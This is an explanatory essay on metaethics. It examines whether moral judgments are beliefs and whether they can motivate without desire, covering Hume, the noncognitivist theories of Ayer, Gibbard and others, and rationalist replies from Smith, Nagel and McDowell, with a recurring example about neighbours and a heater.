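# The noncognitivist challenge to moral rationalism: can knowing a fact move someone to act without a desire?

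## Beliefs, desires, reasons and the positions in dispute

Moral rationalism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. It holds that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a rational agent who grasps one has a reason, and some motivation, to comply, whatever she wanted before. Noncognitivists, who deny that moral judgments are beliefs, have long challenged this view. They start from the claim, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, that knowing a fact moves nobody to act unless she also wants something. Since moral judgments do move people to act, noncognitivists conclude that making one must be something other than believing a fact.

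Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. Both know that their elderly neighbour has no heating tonight and that there is a spare heater in their hall. Ana takes the heater over. Ben stays on the sofa watching a film, though he isn't ill and nobody is stopping him. What does Ana have that Ben lacks?

The difference between Ana and Ben might be a further belief. Perhaps Ana thinks the cold could do the neighbour real harm, or that leaving her in it would be wrong, and Ben has thought of neither. The difference might instead be a desire. Ana may want the neighbour to be warm, or want the other tenants to think well of her, while Ben most wants to see how the film ends. Or Ana may simply have used her reason better. She saw what she should do given the facts and did it, while Ben never worked it out, or worked it out and didn't follow through.

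Philosophers who side with Hume often cite pairs like Ana and Ben. They argue that if belief were enough to motivate action, people with the same belief would respond alike, and people plainly don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of people who all believe that contributing to famine relief is a duty, though some write a cheque to Oxfam and others feel no inclination to. Opponents reply that either such people differ in some other belief, or the one who does nothing has a stronger competing motive, as Ben might have in wanting to watch his film. We can't tell from the story of the heater which explanation is right, since it specifies only two of the many things that Ana and Ben believe.

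### Belief and desire

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher of action, explained the difference between belief and desire in 1957 with a pair of shopping lists. Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, use her example to define the two states. A man shops for groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his cart. The two lists may match word for word. But if butter is on both lists and not in the cart, the shopper should go and get some, whereas the detective should correct her list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because its owner tries to make the world match it. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit.

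Ana should drop her belief that the neighbour's flat is cold if the boiler comes back on. Her desire that the neighbour be warm is different, since the cold is something she sets out to change rather than evidence against the desire.

"Desire" in this literature covers much more than craving or enthusiasm. Ana may be tired, dislike the neighbour and dread the stairs, but she still has a desire in this sense if some state of hers sets the neighbour's being warm as a goal. Even a grudging resolve counts. Someone who does their duty reluctantly is therefore not by itself a counterexample to Hume's claim. However, as Faraci and McPherson point out, it is controversial whether states identified by their function in this way match what people ordinarily mean by "belief" and "desire".

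Ana would also stay on the sofa if she had only a desire. She needs a belief about means as well, here that carrying the heater next door will warm the flat. Faraci and McPherson imagine a shopper who wants butter but believes that butter thrown at the wall will end up in his cart, so he will probably go home without any. The Humean theory of motivation is the thesis that every action requires both a desire and a belief, so belief alone never moves anyone to act.

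Instrumental rationality means taking effective means to ends one already has, and hardly anyone in the debate doubts that reason requires it. Suppose Ben does want the neighbour to be warm, knows that the heater would warm her, wants nothing else more, and still does nothing. He fails by his own standards. If he doesn't care whether she freezes, he doesn't make that mistake, but the rationalist thinks he may be making a different one.

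### Having a motive and having a reason

The word "reason" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Ana's motivating reason for carrying the heater over is the state or consideration that explains why she did it. A normative reason for carrying it over is a consideration that counts in favour of doing so, whether or not it moves anyone to act.

The same consideration can both count in favour of an action and motivate someone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and may also be why she introduces it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is no reason for her, as Chancellor, to do so. In an example from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit,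 a man who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motive for jumping but no normative reason to jump. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate him because he is unaware of it.

"Ben has no motive" and "Ben has no reason" are therefore different claims. The first describes Ben's psychology, and watching him for an evening might do much to confirm it. The second means that nothing counts in favour of his carrying the heater over, which we couldn't establish by watching him. A reason can also exist but be outweighed. If Ben were alone with a feverish child, the neighbour's need would still count in favour of going, though the child's need might outweigh it.

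Some philosophers think that if a person has no motive to do something, this can show that he has no reason to do it. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire he has, or only if he could reason his way to it from motives he already has. On such a view, Ben may have no reason to help if he is completely indifferent. But this is a theory of normative reasons, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that Ben sits still.

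Philosophers also disagree about what a motivating reason is. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2023) takes it to be a psychological state that causes the action. In Ana's case, this is her desire that the neighbour be warm together with her belief about the heater. Jonathan Dancy and others think it is the consideration Ana had in mind, namely that the neighbour is cold. Smith objects that people sometimes act for reasons while on autopilot, with no consideration in mind, as he does in the first hour after he wakes up. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) allows that considerations motivate in a sense, but only because of background desires and beliefs. That seems a sensible compromise, though anyone who thinks that beliefs can motivate on their own will deny that a background desire is needed.

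### Moral judgments and moral facts

Suppose Ana tells Ben that he ought to have taken the heater round. Cognitivists hold that she expresses a belief, which can be true or false. Noncognitivists hold that she expresses a desire-like attitude, a plan or a prescription rather than a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* presents noncognitivism as combining a claim about language, that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions, with a claim about minds, that people who utter them are not typically expressing beliefs. The claim about minds is the one that bears on motivation, because if Ana's judgment is already something like a desire, there is no puzzle about how it moves her to act.

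A cognitivist need not think that any moral judgments are true. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended the error theory, which holds that moral judgments are beliefs but are all mistaken, much as beliefs about unicorns are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) classifies positions by two questions: do moral claims purport to report facts, and are some of them true? Realists answer yes to both. Error theorists answer yes to the first and no to the second, while noncognitivists answer no to the first. Some definitions of realism require only the two yes answers, but the stronger and more usual sort also holds that some moral judgments are made true by facts that do not depend on our thinking the judgments true.

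Realists need not be rationalists. The American philosophers Peter Railton and David Brink hold that moral facts are natural facts, compatible with everything the sciences find. Neither thinks that a moral fact must give everyone who knows it a reason to act, or move them to act.

### What "rationalism" covers

"Moral rationalism" refers to several claims. Birondo, in *Rationalism in Ethics*, separates an epistemological, a motivational and a metaethical thesis, and remarks that rationalists of the modern period tended to defend all three together, although the logical relations between them are unsettled. Jones and Schroeter (2018), in *The Many Moral Rationalisms*, count four, because they distinguish the thesis that moral requirements are constituted by practical reason from the thesis that they entail valid reasons for action. Three claims need to be distinguished in the dispute with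 noncognitivists.

- Moral truths are known by reason. Ana needs her eyes to learn that the neighbour is cold. According to this claim she needs only reflection to learn that, if someone is cold and one can easily help, one ought to.
- Moral requirements give every rational agent a reason. If Ben ought to help, he has a reason to help, whatever he wants.
- Grasping a moral requirement moves every rational agent. If Ben is rational and sees that he ought to help, he has some motivation to do so.

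Only the claims about reasons and motivation are at issue here. Someone could accept that we know moral truths by reflection, as we know arithmetic, and still wonder why knowing them should motivate Ben to get off the sofa.

Birondo describes a strong and a weak version of the claim about reasons. On the strong version, the agent always has most reason to do what morality requires. On the weak version, she has a reason to do it, but another reason, such as one of prudence, might outweigh it. Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, adds that moral reasons must be unconditional, meaning that they do not depend on the agent's having certain desires. A follower of Hume finds this requirement the hardest to accept. Ana has a familiar kind of reason to act if a heater would warm her own cold feet, but Ben is supposed to have a reason to act if it would warm a stranger's, even if he has no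 interest in strangers.

### Two necessary links

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up a link between moral judgment and motive with a link between moral facts and reasons.

Motivational internalism is the thesis that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it. Other desires may outweigh that motivation, and most internalists allow exceptions for conditions such as depression. Motivational externalism denies this and holds that the link between moral judgment and motivation is contingent, however common it may be. The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make sincere moral judgments but isn't motivated by them at all. Ben would be an amoralist if he sincerely said "Yes, I ought to take it round" but had no motivation to do it.

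The other link is from moral facts to reasons. Necessarily, if Ben morally ought to help, he has a reason to help. This could be true even if Ben had never made a moral judgment. Internalism could be true even if there were no moral facts, and many noncognitivists believe both that it is true and that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a woman might judge it right to keep a promise without judging that she has any reason to keep it, because she has never thought about how rightness and reasons are related. If that is possible, a moral judgment might fail to motivate someone even if moral facts always give reasons.

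People are tempted to conflate the two because they assume that a reason must be capable of moving the person who has it. If moral facts also give everyone reasons, then everyone must be capable of being moved to act as morality requires. But Ben might exercise this capacity only after long and careful thought, so it doesn't follow that he is motivated as soon as he makes a moral judgment.

On Mackie's reading of Plato, knowing the Form of the Good both tells people what to do and ensures that they do it, whatever their contrary inclinations. Mackie thought objective values would have to be like this, and concluded that there are none. Almost all contemporary philosophers, including realists, deny that moral knowledge must overpower every other motive. They still disagree about whether it must supply any motive at all.

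### Who denies what

Smith sets out three claims that seem inconsistent. The first is that moral judgments are beliefs about objective facts. The second is that anyone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it. The third, the Humean theory of motivation, is that motivation requires both a desire and a belief about means, and that these are distinct states. Metaethical theories differ over which claim to reject. A. J. Ayer, a noncognitivist, denied that moral judgments are beliefs. Philippa Foot denied the necessary link between judgment and motivation. John McDowell and Thomas Nagel both rejected the Humean theory, Nagel as part of a rationalist account of ethics.

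Smith keeps all three claims. On his account, Ana's judgment that it is right to help is a belief about what everyone would want if fully rational. Reason requires that anyone with this belief have the corresponding desire. Ana meets the requirement, so she has the desire, and it moves her just as Hume thought. Ben may hold the same belief but lack the desire, which violates the requirement. The weak point is the assumption that fully rational people would all want the same things. An error theorist can accept Smith's whole analysis, including the consistency of the three claims, but deny that fully rational people would agree, and so deny that there are any moral facts of the kind he describes. Smith first worked out the account at length in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He now concedes that the book failed to establish this agreement, and he argues for moral reasons from the nature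 of agency instead.

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 69% of those who answered the relevant questions accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards noncognitivism. They were almost evenly split on internalism about moral motivation, which noncognitivism relies on as a premise, with 41% favouring it and 39% favouring externalism.

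| Position | Moral judgments are beliefs | Judging an act right necessarily brings some motive | Motivation always needs a desire | Moral facts give every rational agent a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivists, such as Ayer | Deny | Accept | Accept | Deny that there are such facts |
| Anti-Humean rationalists, such as Nagel | Accept | Accept | Deny | Accept |
| Externalist realists, such as Railton and Brink | Accept | Deny | Accept | Deny |
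| Smith | Accepts | Accepts, if the agent is rational | Accepts | Accepts |

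## The argument from motivation to noncognitivism

The argument from motivation goes back to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume argued that morality does not come from reason. He was attacking rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that right and wrong consist in eternal relations of fitness, the same for every rational being. Noncognitivists have since turned his argument into one about whether moral judgments are beliefs.

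### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with abstract relations of ideas, as in arithmetic, while probable reasoning deals with causes and effects, known from experience. He argues that neither can move anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared about nothing he could learn from the total, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Likewise, it cannot concern us that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reasoning only directs it. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

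Hume also argues that reason cannot oppose a passion. On his view, a passion represents nothing, so it can't be false or contradict the truth. We call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, for instance that a fruit will taste good, or when it leads us to choose means that won't work. Even then, the mistake lies in the belief. Someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger need not be making such a mistake.

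Few philosophers would now agree that passions represent nothing, since Ana's desire that her neighbour be warm is about her neighbour. But philosophers can still use direction of fit to make a similar point, because a desire is not defective merely for failing to match the world. According to Hume, reason seems to move us because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them and mistake their influence for that of reason.

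Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, applies this to morals. He argues that people would not take such trouble to teach morality if it had no influence on what people feel and do. Experience, he adds, confirms that thoughts of duty and injustice drive people to some acts and deter them from others. Since he holds that reason by itself has no such influence, and that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive", he infers that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. The same section contains Hume's better-known complaint that moralists slide from "is" to "ought" without explanation. Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, treats that complaint as a separate point about logic and holds that the argument from motivation does not depend on it.

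Scholars dispute whether Hume was a noncognitivist. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the vice in it, and says you won't find it until you look within yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. That sounds like noncognitivism, but he immediately compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, and Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, thinks the comparison counts against the noncognitivist reading. "This rose is red" is true or false even if a rose's redness is only its tendency to affect normal observers in a certain way. Similarly, "this act is vicious" might be true because the act would arouse disapproval in a suitably informed and impartial spectator.

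Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, likewise argues that Hume's philosophy of mind lets him hold both that moral judgments are beliefs and that they motivate. Joyce (2009), in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, doubts that Hume was a noncognitivist in any straightforward sense and suspects his position may be indeterminate in modern terms.

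On Pigden's reading, Hume means by "reason" the power of inference, which is only one way of acquiring beliefs. People also form beliefs from sensation and feeling, as when someone bites into her breakfast and believes that it is delicious. Hume's argument would then show at most that we don't infer that murder is vicious, though we might still believe it. To derive noncognitivism from the *Treatise*, one has to assume that every genuine belief is a product of reason.

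### The modern version

Later philosophers avoid that assumption by talking about beliefs directly. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist who rejects the argument, gave it a three-line form that Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, takes as his starting point. In paraphrase it runs:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to act accordingly.
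2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate people nor produce any other state that does.
3. So moral judgments are not beliefs.

The first premise is motivational internalism. The premise about beliefs is stronger than the Humean theory of motivation, which says only that action always requires a desire as well as a belief. Suppose Ana's belief that her neighbour is cold produces a desire that the neighbour be warm, without help from anything she already wants. That desire and her belief about the heater then lead her to go next door. Her action involves a desire, as the Humean theory requires, but the process began with a belief. Pigden puts this by saying that a belief that can't be the mother of an action might still be its grandmother.

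If ordinary beliefs could produce new desires by themselves, moral judgments might be beliefs that do so too. The noncognitivist therefore needs the strong Humean premise that beliefs never produce new desires by themselves, but only help a person identify means to what they already want. Smith accepts the Humean theory but rejects this strong premise, so he can treat moral judgments as beliefs that motivate rational people.

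All three lines concern states of mind, so nothing follows directly about whether there are moral facts. If the argument works, Ana's judgment that she ought to help is not a belief that some moral fact obtains. The conclusion that no such fact exists requires another premise, perhaps that we have no grounds for positing facts that none of our judgments are about.

The noncognitivist's claims about minds are also logically distinct from those about language, as Kalderon (2007) stresses in *Moral Fictionalism, the Frege-Geach Problem, and Reasonable Inference*. Kalderon thinks that moral sentences have a distinctively moral subject matter, but that accepting one is not believing it.

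### How noncognitivists explain motivation

Noncognitivists agree that anyone who makes a sincere moral judgment is already in a motivating state, but they disagree about what kind of state it is.

In 1936, A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express feelings. In his example, "Stealing money is wrong", the word "wrong" adds no factual content to "stealing money". It shows the speaker's disapproval, much as a tone of horror would, and someone who disapproves of stealing is already inclined against it.

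In 1937 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that any account of the word "good" must respect its "magnetism", by which he meant that someone who recognises that a thing is good thereby acquires a stronger tendency to act in its favour. He therefore rejected defining "good" as "what most people approve of", since a person can know what the majority approves of and feel no pull towards it. On his own account, people who call something good express a favourable attitude and tend to arouse the same attitude in their hearers.

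R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought in the 1950s that moral judgments were closer to commands than to exclamations. If Ana sincerely judges that she ought to take the heater round, she commits herself to the instruction "Let me take it round" and to prescribing the same for anyone else in a relevantly similar position. Someone who sincerely assents to an instruction addressed to herself carries it out if she can. This tight link between judgment and action left Hare with a problem about weakness of will. He had to say that people who don't do what they think they ought to do are psychologically unable to do it, or aren't using "ought" in its full sense.

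Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, argues for a looser connection between moral judgment and motivation. He holds that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, often together with attitudes towards other people's attitudes, so that someone who thinks cruelty is wrong disapproves both of cruelty and of people who tolerate it. Such an attitude need not always show itself in a predictable way. Blackburn's example is Othello, who still loves Desdemona as he smothers her.

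The American philosopher Allan Gibbard argues in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that to conclude that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. People make plans even for situations they will never be in. (He treats moral wrongness more specifically, in terms of when to feel guilt and anger.) On this account, when Ana concludes that she should help, she settles what to do rather than discovering a further fact beyond the cold flat and the spare heater. Since she believes that the heater will warm the flat, she picks it up.

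Ben may know everything Ana knows and still have chosen the film. If he says "I ought to go" but doesn't go, perhaps he has adopted the plan and keeps putting it off, or is only repeating what people expect him to say. When Ana judges that Ben should have gone, she is planning what to do if she were in his position. His plan for that position is different, so they disagree, although neither is mistaken about the neighbour or the heater.

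Internalism requires only that a moral judgment bring some motivation, not that it produce action. Noncognitivists can therefore accept that if action always takes both a belief and a desire, a judgment that is only a desire can't produce action by itself. Once Ana plans to help, she has a goal, even if she hasn't yet thought of the heater.

The main problem for noncognitivism is explaining sentences where a moral word occurs in a clause that nobody asserts. The British philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem, drawing on the German logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who says "If it is wrong to leave her cold, it is wrong to tell Ben to leave her cold" need not disapprove of anything. If "wrong" expresses disapproval only when a speaker asserts that something is wrong, it seems to mean something different after "if". If so, we could not validly infer from this conditional and "It is wrong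 to leave her cold" that it is wrong to tell Ben to leave her cold.

Noncognitivists usually reply that the conditional expresses a commitment about which attitudes go together, so a person who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion has clashing attitudes. Critics doubt that such a clash is a contradiction. Others try to soften the problem with hybrid theories. Eggers (2016), in *Nothing new in Ecumenia*, describes these theories as holding that moral sentences express both beliefs and desire-like states.

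### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if internalism and the strong Humean premise are both true, noncognitivism does not obviously follow, partly because the word "necessarily" appears in Shafer-Landau's premise about moral judgments but not in his premise about beliefs.

Philosophers usually take internalism as a claim about concepts, on which a state that left someone entirely unmoved wouldn't count as a moral judgment. The premise "Beliefs by themselves do not motivate" sounds more like a claim about human psychology. Eggers points out that from these two premises we can infer only that moral judgments are, as a matter of psychological fact, not just beliefs, and not that they couldn't be. Yet most noncognitivists are defending a claim about what moral language conventionally expresses, and facts about people's mental states don't settle that, since people can express regret by saying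 "sorry" when they feel none.

A noncognitivist can repair the argument by making the strong Humean premise a necessary truth as well, so that it says no belief *could* motivate by itself. The argument is then valid, but the premise is harder to defend. Hume could appeal to common experience of merchants and fruit, whereas his successors must show that the nature of belief prevents it from motivating alone. They could instead settle for a conclusion about human psychology, though that would not be noncognitivism as most of its defenders understand it.

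Eggers also thinks the argument needs less from internalism than its defenders usually claim. If beliefs can't motivate by themselves at all, it is enough that moral judgments can, even if they don't always do so. Depression or exhaustion might sometimes prevent a judgment from producing any motive, but the judgment would still have a capacity that no belief has. The motive also doesn't have to be to perform the act that one judges right. For example, Ana's judgment that Ben ought to go may move her to nag him.

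This weaker premise is much harder to refute by pointing to an amoralist, because one unmoved person doesn't show that the capacity is missing. Shafer-Landau, who uses the amoralist against internalism, accepts that moral judgments motivate by their own nature when nothing interferes. He would therefore have to attack the Humean premise.

Other ways of weakening internalism suit the noncognitivist less well. Several philosophers, including Smith and Korsgaard, claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* notes that philosophers have seen this rationalist form of internalism as compatible with cognitivism, and so as undercutting the Humean argument. On Smith's account, for instance, a belief and the person's rationality together produce the motive.

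Hume wrote only that people are "often" governed by their duties, and Pigden thinks this premise is too weak to support a deductive argument. Even if some moral judgments motivate by themselves and no beliefs do, the moral judgments that don't motivate might still be beliefs. He therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation: moral judgments often produce new desires unaided, beliefs never do, and the best explanation is that moral judgments aren't beliefs. A second inference of the same kind then leads to whichever noncognitivist theory best explains this conclusion. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it fails if the two claims about what produces new desires are false, and Pigden denies both.

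He denies that we know moral judgments motivate people without the help of a desire. Warnings on cigarette packets influence smokers, and signs reading "Danger: High Voltage" keep people away from equipment, but only because people don't want to die. Moral opinions might influence us in the same way. Parents tell their children what is right and also bring them up to want to do it.

He also holds that a belief can produce a new desire without identifying a means to satisfy an old one. A man on the sofa learns that there is beer in the fridge and begins to want one. Before that he had no desire for beer, only a disposition to want one if he learned it was there. At forty, Thomas Hobbes found a copy of Euclid open at Pythagoras's theorem. He declared the theorem impossible, traced the proof back through earlier propositions, and fell in love with geometry. His new desire to study it wasn't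 a desire for a means to anything he already wanted.

A noncognitivist can fairly answer that the same proof does not move most people, so something besides Hobbes's beliefs must have helped to move him. Pigden accepts this, and allows that the Humean premise might survive if reworded to say that a belief motivates only with the help of a desire or a disposition to acquire one. The argument would still work with that premise, provided that moral judgments need no such help. But this seems hard to establish by observation, because a judgment that motivates by itself would look just like one that motivates through a disposition that almost everybody has.

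Pigden's other charge is that the argument begs the question. Hume supports his claim about reason by surveying the kinds of belief, those about relations of ideas and those about causes and effects, and finding that none motivates alone. Moral beliefs aren't on his list, so anyone who takes them to be genuine beliefs will say that he has left out the ones that do motivate. The charge seems right about Hume's survey, but it doesn't apply to a noncognitivist who argues instead from the nature of belief in general, for example that a state that is supposed to match the world can't by itself give anyone a goal.

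Jon Tresan objects that noncognitivism doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Nothing counts as a planet unless it orbits a star, but a planet is a ball of rock or gas that could have existed without orbiting anything. Similarly, perhaps a belief counts as a moral judgment only when a suitable motive accompanies it. Internalism would then be true because of how we use the term "moral judgment". The judgment would still be a belief, and a separate desire would provide the motivation, as Hume thought. Ben might have exactly the same belief as Ana, though only hers would count as a moral judgment.

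Tresan's objection shows that Shafer-Landau's three-line argument is invalid as it stands. Its premise about moral judgments is that a motive always accompanies them, while its premise about beliefs is only that a belief cannot motivate or produce a motive by itself. Noncognitivists can close the gap by claiming that the judgment itself motivates, as in Eggers's version of the premise, but then they need evidence for this stronger claim. They usually point out that we hesitate to credit a sincere moral judgment to anyone who is wholly unmoved, but Tresan's proposal explains that hesitation just as well.

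A better argument for noncognitivists is that motives change along with judgments. Eggers quotes an example from Mark Schroeder, an American philosopher, in which you persuade a friend that she ought to give money to the charity CARE. When a collector then knocks at the door, you expect her to no longer be indifferent. If a moral judgment is a desire-like state, this is expected, because changing her mind changed what she was motivated to do. If the judgment were a belief merely accompanied by a desire, that wouldn't explain why the desire arose when it did. But Tresan can borrow Pigden's explanation that most people already want to do what is right, so a new belief about what is right regularly leads to a new desire.

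The noncognitivist can argue that their explanation is better but cannot prove it. Smith goes further, at least for judgments about what is desirable in itself. He thinks the only argument for noncognitivism about these judgments is that it would be the one remaining theory if no cognitivist account fit a naturalistic picture of the world.

### The version about reasons

A Humean can also challenge the rationalist without taking any view of what moral judgments are. This version concerns normative reasons. Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, who rejects it, states its central premise as the claim that all reasons for action derive from desires. The argument can be set out as follows:

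1. If there are moral facts of the kind rationalists believe in, they give every rational agent a reason to act, whatever she wants.
2. Reason is only instrumental, so a fact gives someone a reason only if it bears on how to get what she wants.
3. For any fact, there could be a rational agent who wants nothing that the fact bears on.
4. So there are no moral facts of that kind.

Suppose Ben has no desire that taking the heater to his neighbour would satisfy. He doesn't care about the neighbour or about Ana's opinion of him, and he won't feel guilty tomorrow. If reason is only instrumental, the fact that the neighbour is cold gives him no reason to get up. Ana can tell him more about frostbite, but unless something she says bears on what he wants, he can accept it all and stay where he is without being inconsistent.

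The rationalist's requirement is supposed to hold for any rational being. Even if every human being had some sympathy for people who are cold, that wouldn't rescue the rationalist, because everyone's reason to help would still depend on what human beings happen to want. Hume pressed this point against Clarke and his allies, who thought that the measures of right and wrong bound even God. He wrote that knowing virtue is different from bringing the will into line with it. The rationalist must therefore prove that moral relations have a necessary connection to the will, one that holds in every well-disposed mind, however else those minds differ. Hume thought no such proof possible, because we learn only from experience what influences what.

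Hume's demand is about what moves the will, while the premise about instrumental reason is about what counts in favour of acting. A rationalist can say that the neighbour's need counts in favour of Ben's going even if he is too callous to be moved by it. To block this reply, the Humean has to tie reasons to possible motives, as Bernard Williams did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

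The Humean theory of motivation doesn't imply that what people want for its own sake is beyond rational criticism. Smith accepts the theory and still thinks that such desires are open to rational criticism.

This argument also differs from Shafer-Landau's in its conclusion, which is that there are no facts of a certain kind. Error theorists and realists like Railton can both accept that conclusion and still think that moral judgments are beliefs. Noncognitivists who use the argument against rationalists need not believe its instrumental premise. On an account like Gibbard's, when Ana says that Ben has a reason to help, she expresses a plan to give weight to the neighbour's need if she were in Ben's place, and she can say this regardless of what Ben wants.

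## Whether action always needs a desire

The noncognitivist needs the strong Humean premise, but the best-known arguments are for the weaker Humean theory of motivation. That theory is easier to defend but may not help the noncognitivist much.

### Smith's argument from goals

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued for the weaker thesis in three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
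2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

The first step reflects how we explain actions. We give Ana's reason for taking the heater next door by saying what she was trying to achieve. If she had tripped and sent the heater sliding through the neighbour's door, we could explain how it got there, but the explanation wouldn't give a reason of hers.

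The second step relies on direction of fit. If the neighbour's flat is cold, Ana has reason to give up a belief that it is warm, but no reason to give up the goal that the neighbour be warm. Smith (1988) concludes in *Reason and Desire* that this difference makes beliefs by nature the wrong kind of state to supply a goal.

The third step is partly a decision about how to use the word "desire". Someone might object that the world must also fit an intention to visit Paris, and that an intention isn't a desire. But the objection wouldn't help a philosopher who thinks that belief can motivate by itself, since few people would call an intention a belief.

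If all this is right, Ana had a desire when she picked up the heater. But the argument leaves open how she came by it. She may have had it for years, or her belief about the cold flat may have produced it that evening. In his reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit complained that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour.

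### Can we define direction of fit?

Smith later tried to replace the metaphor of Anscombe's shopping lists with a definition. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when it appears to the person that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and dispose her to bring it about.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples to Smith's test. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Fred stays sure it won't rain while admitting that the black clouds make it look as if it will, so by Smith's test his belief behaves like a desire. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win whenever they start losing, so her desire behaves like a belief.

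The natural repair is to say that a belief tends to disappear when the person comes to *believe* the opposite, which is true but uses belief to explain belief. Others say that beliefs ought to change when they don't match the world, whereas desires need not. Sobel and Copp think this version is circular too. A false belief is defective and an unsatisfied desire isn't, but only because beliefs are the sort of state that can be true, which is what direction of fit was meant to explain.

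These objections weaken the definition more than the everyday contrast between belief and desire. We can tell Ana's belief that the flat is cold from her desire that it be warm without defining either. But a noncognitivist who wants to show that no belief *could* supply a goal needs more than a contrast between typical cases. Humeans often assume that desires are necessary for motivation because they have a special feature, such as their direction of fit, that beliefs can't have. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) argues that this assumption faces a series of apparent counterexamples.

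### Desires that come from reasoning

In his 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel accepts that a desire underlies every intentional action. But he thinks some desires are themselves "motivated", meaning that we arrive at them by deliberating. Sometimes another desire motivates the new one, as when someone who wants a drink comes to want to find a shop. In other cases, according to Nagel, a belief motivates the new desire.

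Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose Ana learns in June that her landlord will turn off the heating in January. She is warm now and doesn't crave a heater, but she sees that she will need one and starts wanting to have one ready. Nagel would agree that she now has this desire. But he thinks we attribute it to her because her future need moves her, so the desire can't explain why the need moves her.

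A Humean will answer that Ana already wanted not to be cold in future. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of action, suggested that we often don't mention such desires because everyone takes them for granted. Nagel gives another example, in which you realise that your heel is on a man's gouty toe and at once want to move your foot. The realisation may produce the desire by itself, or you may already have wanted not to hurt people. Smith thinks that our ordinary talk about such cases is too unsystematic to show which explanation is right.

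He also thinks Nagel describes the dispute misleadingly. If Ana believes that it is Tuesday and that the shop shuts early on Tuesdays, she will infer that it shuts early today. Her first two beliefs explain the third, but they aren't her *motives* for holding it. In the same way, a belief might rationally produce a desire without being a motive for it. Nagel could therefore accept all of Smith's argument from goals and still hold that reason gives people new desires.

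A rationalist also need not say that beliefs produce desires. Smith distinguishes belief-rationalists from desire-rationalists. Suppose both agree that any fully rational person who believes that she can give someone what he wants will have some desire to do so. The belief-rationalist thinks that the belief produces this desire, the way premises lead to a conclusion. The desire-rationalist thinks that every fully rational person already wants other people's desires satisfied, because reason requires it, and that the belief only identifies a way to satisfy them.

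The desire-rationalist can accept even the strong Humean premise. He agrees with Hume about how new desires arise, but holds that reason sometimes requires us to desire something for its own sake. So even if the strong premise is true, it would refute only one kind of rationalism.

### Seeing what is needed

John McDowell goes further than Nagel and holds that a virtuous person's view of a situation can move her without a separate desire. On this account, Ana sees the neighbour's cold flat as a reason to help, and to see it that way is already to be moved. Ben knows that the flat is cold but doesn't fully appreciate why that matters, so his lack of motivation is a failure of understanding. Philosophers sometimes call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire".

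Humeans object that such a state would have incompatible directions of fit. When it didn't match the world, it would have to give way, as a belief does, and also persist, as a desire does. Margaret Little, a philosopher sympathetic to McDowell, answers that the two directions can concern different propositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Ana's state is like a belief that the neighbour's warmth *ought to be* promoted, and like a desire that the neighbour *be* warm. A cold flat gives her no grounds for abandoning either. If she learned that the neighbour was away for the week, she would have grounds for revising the belief.

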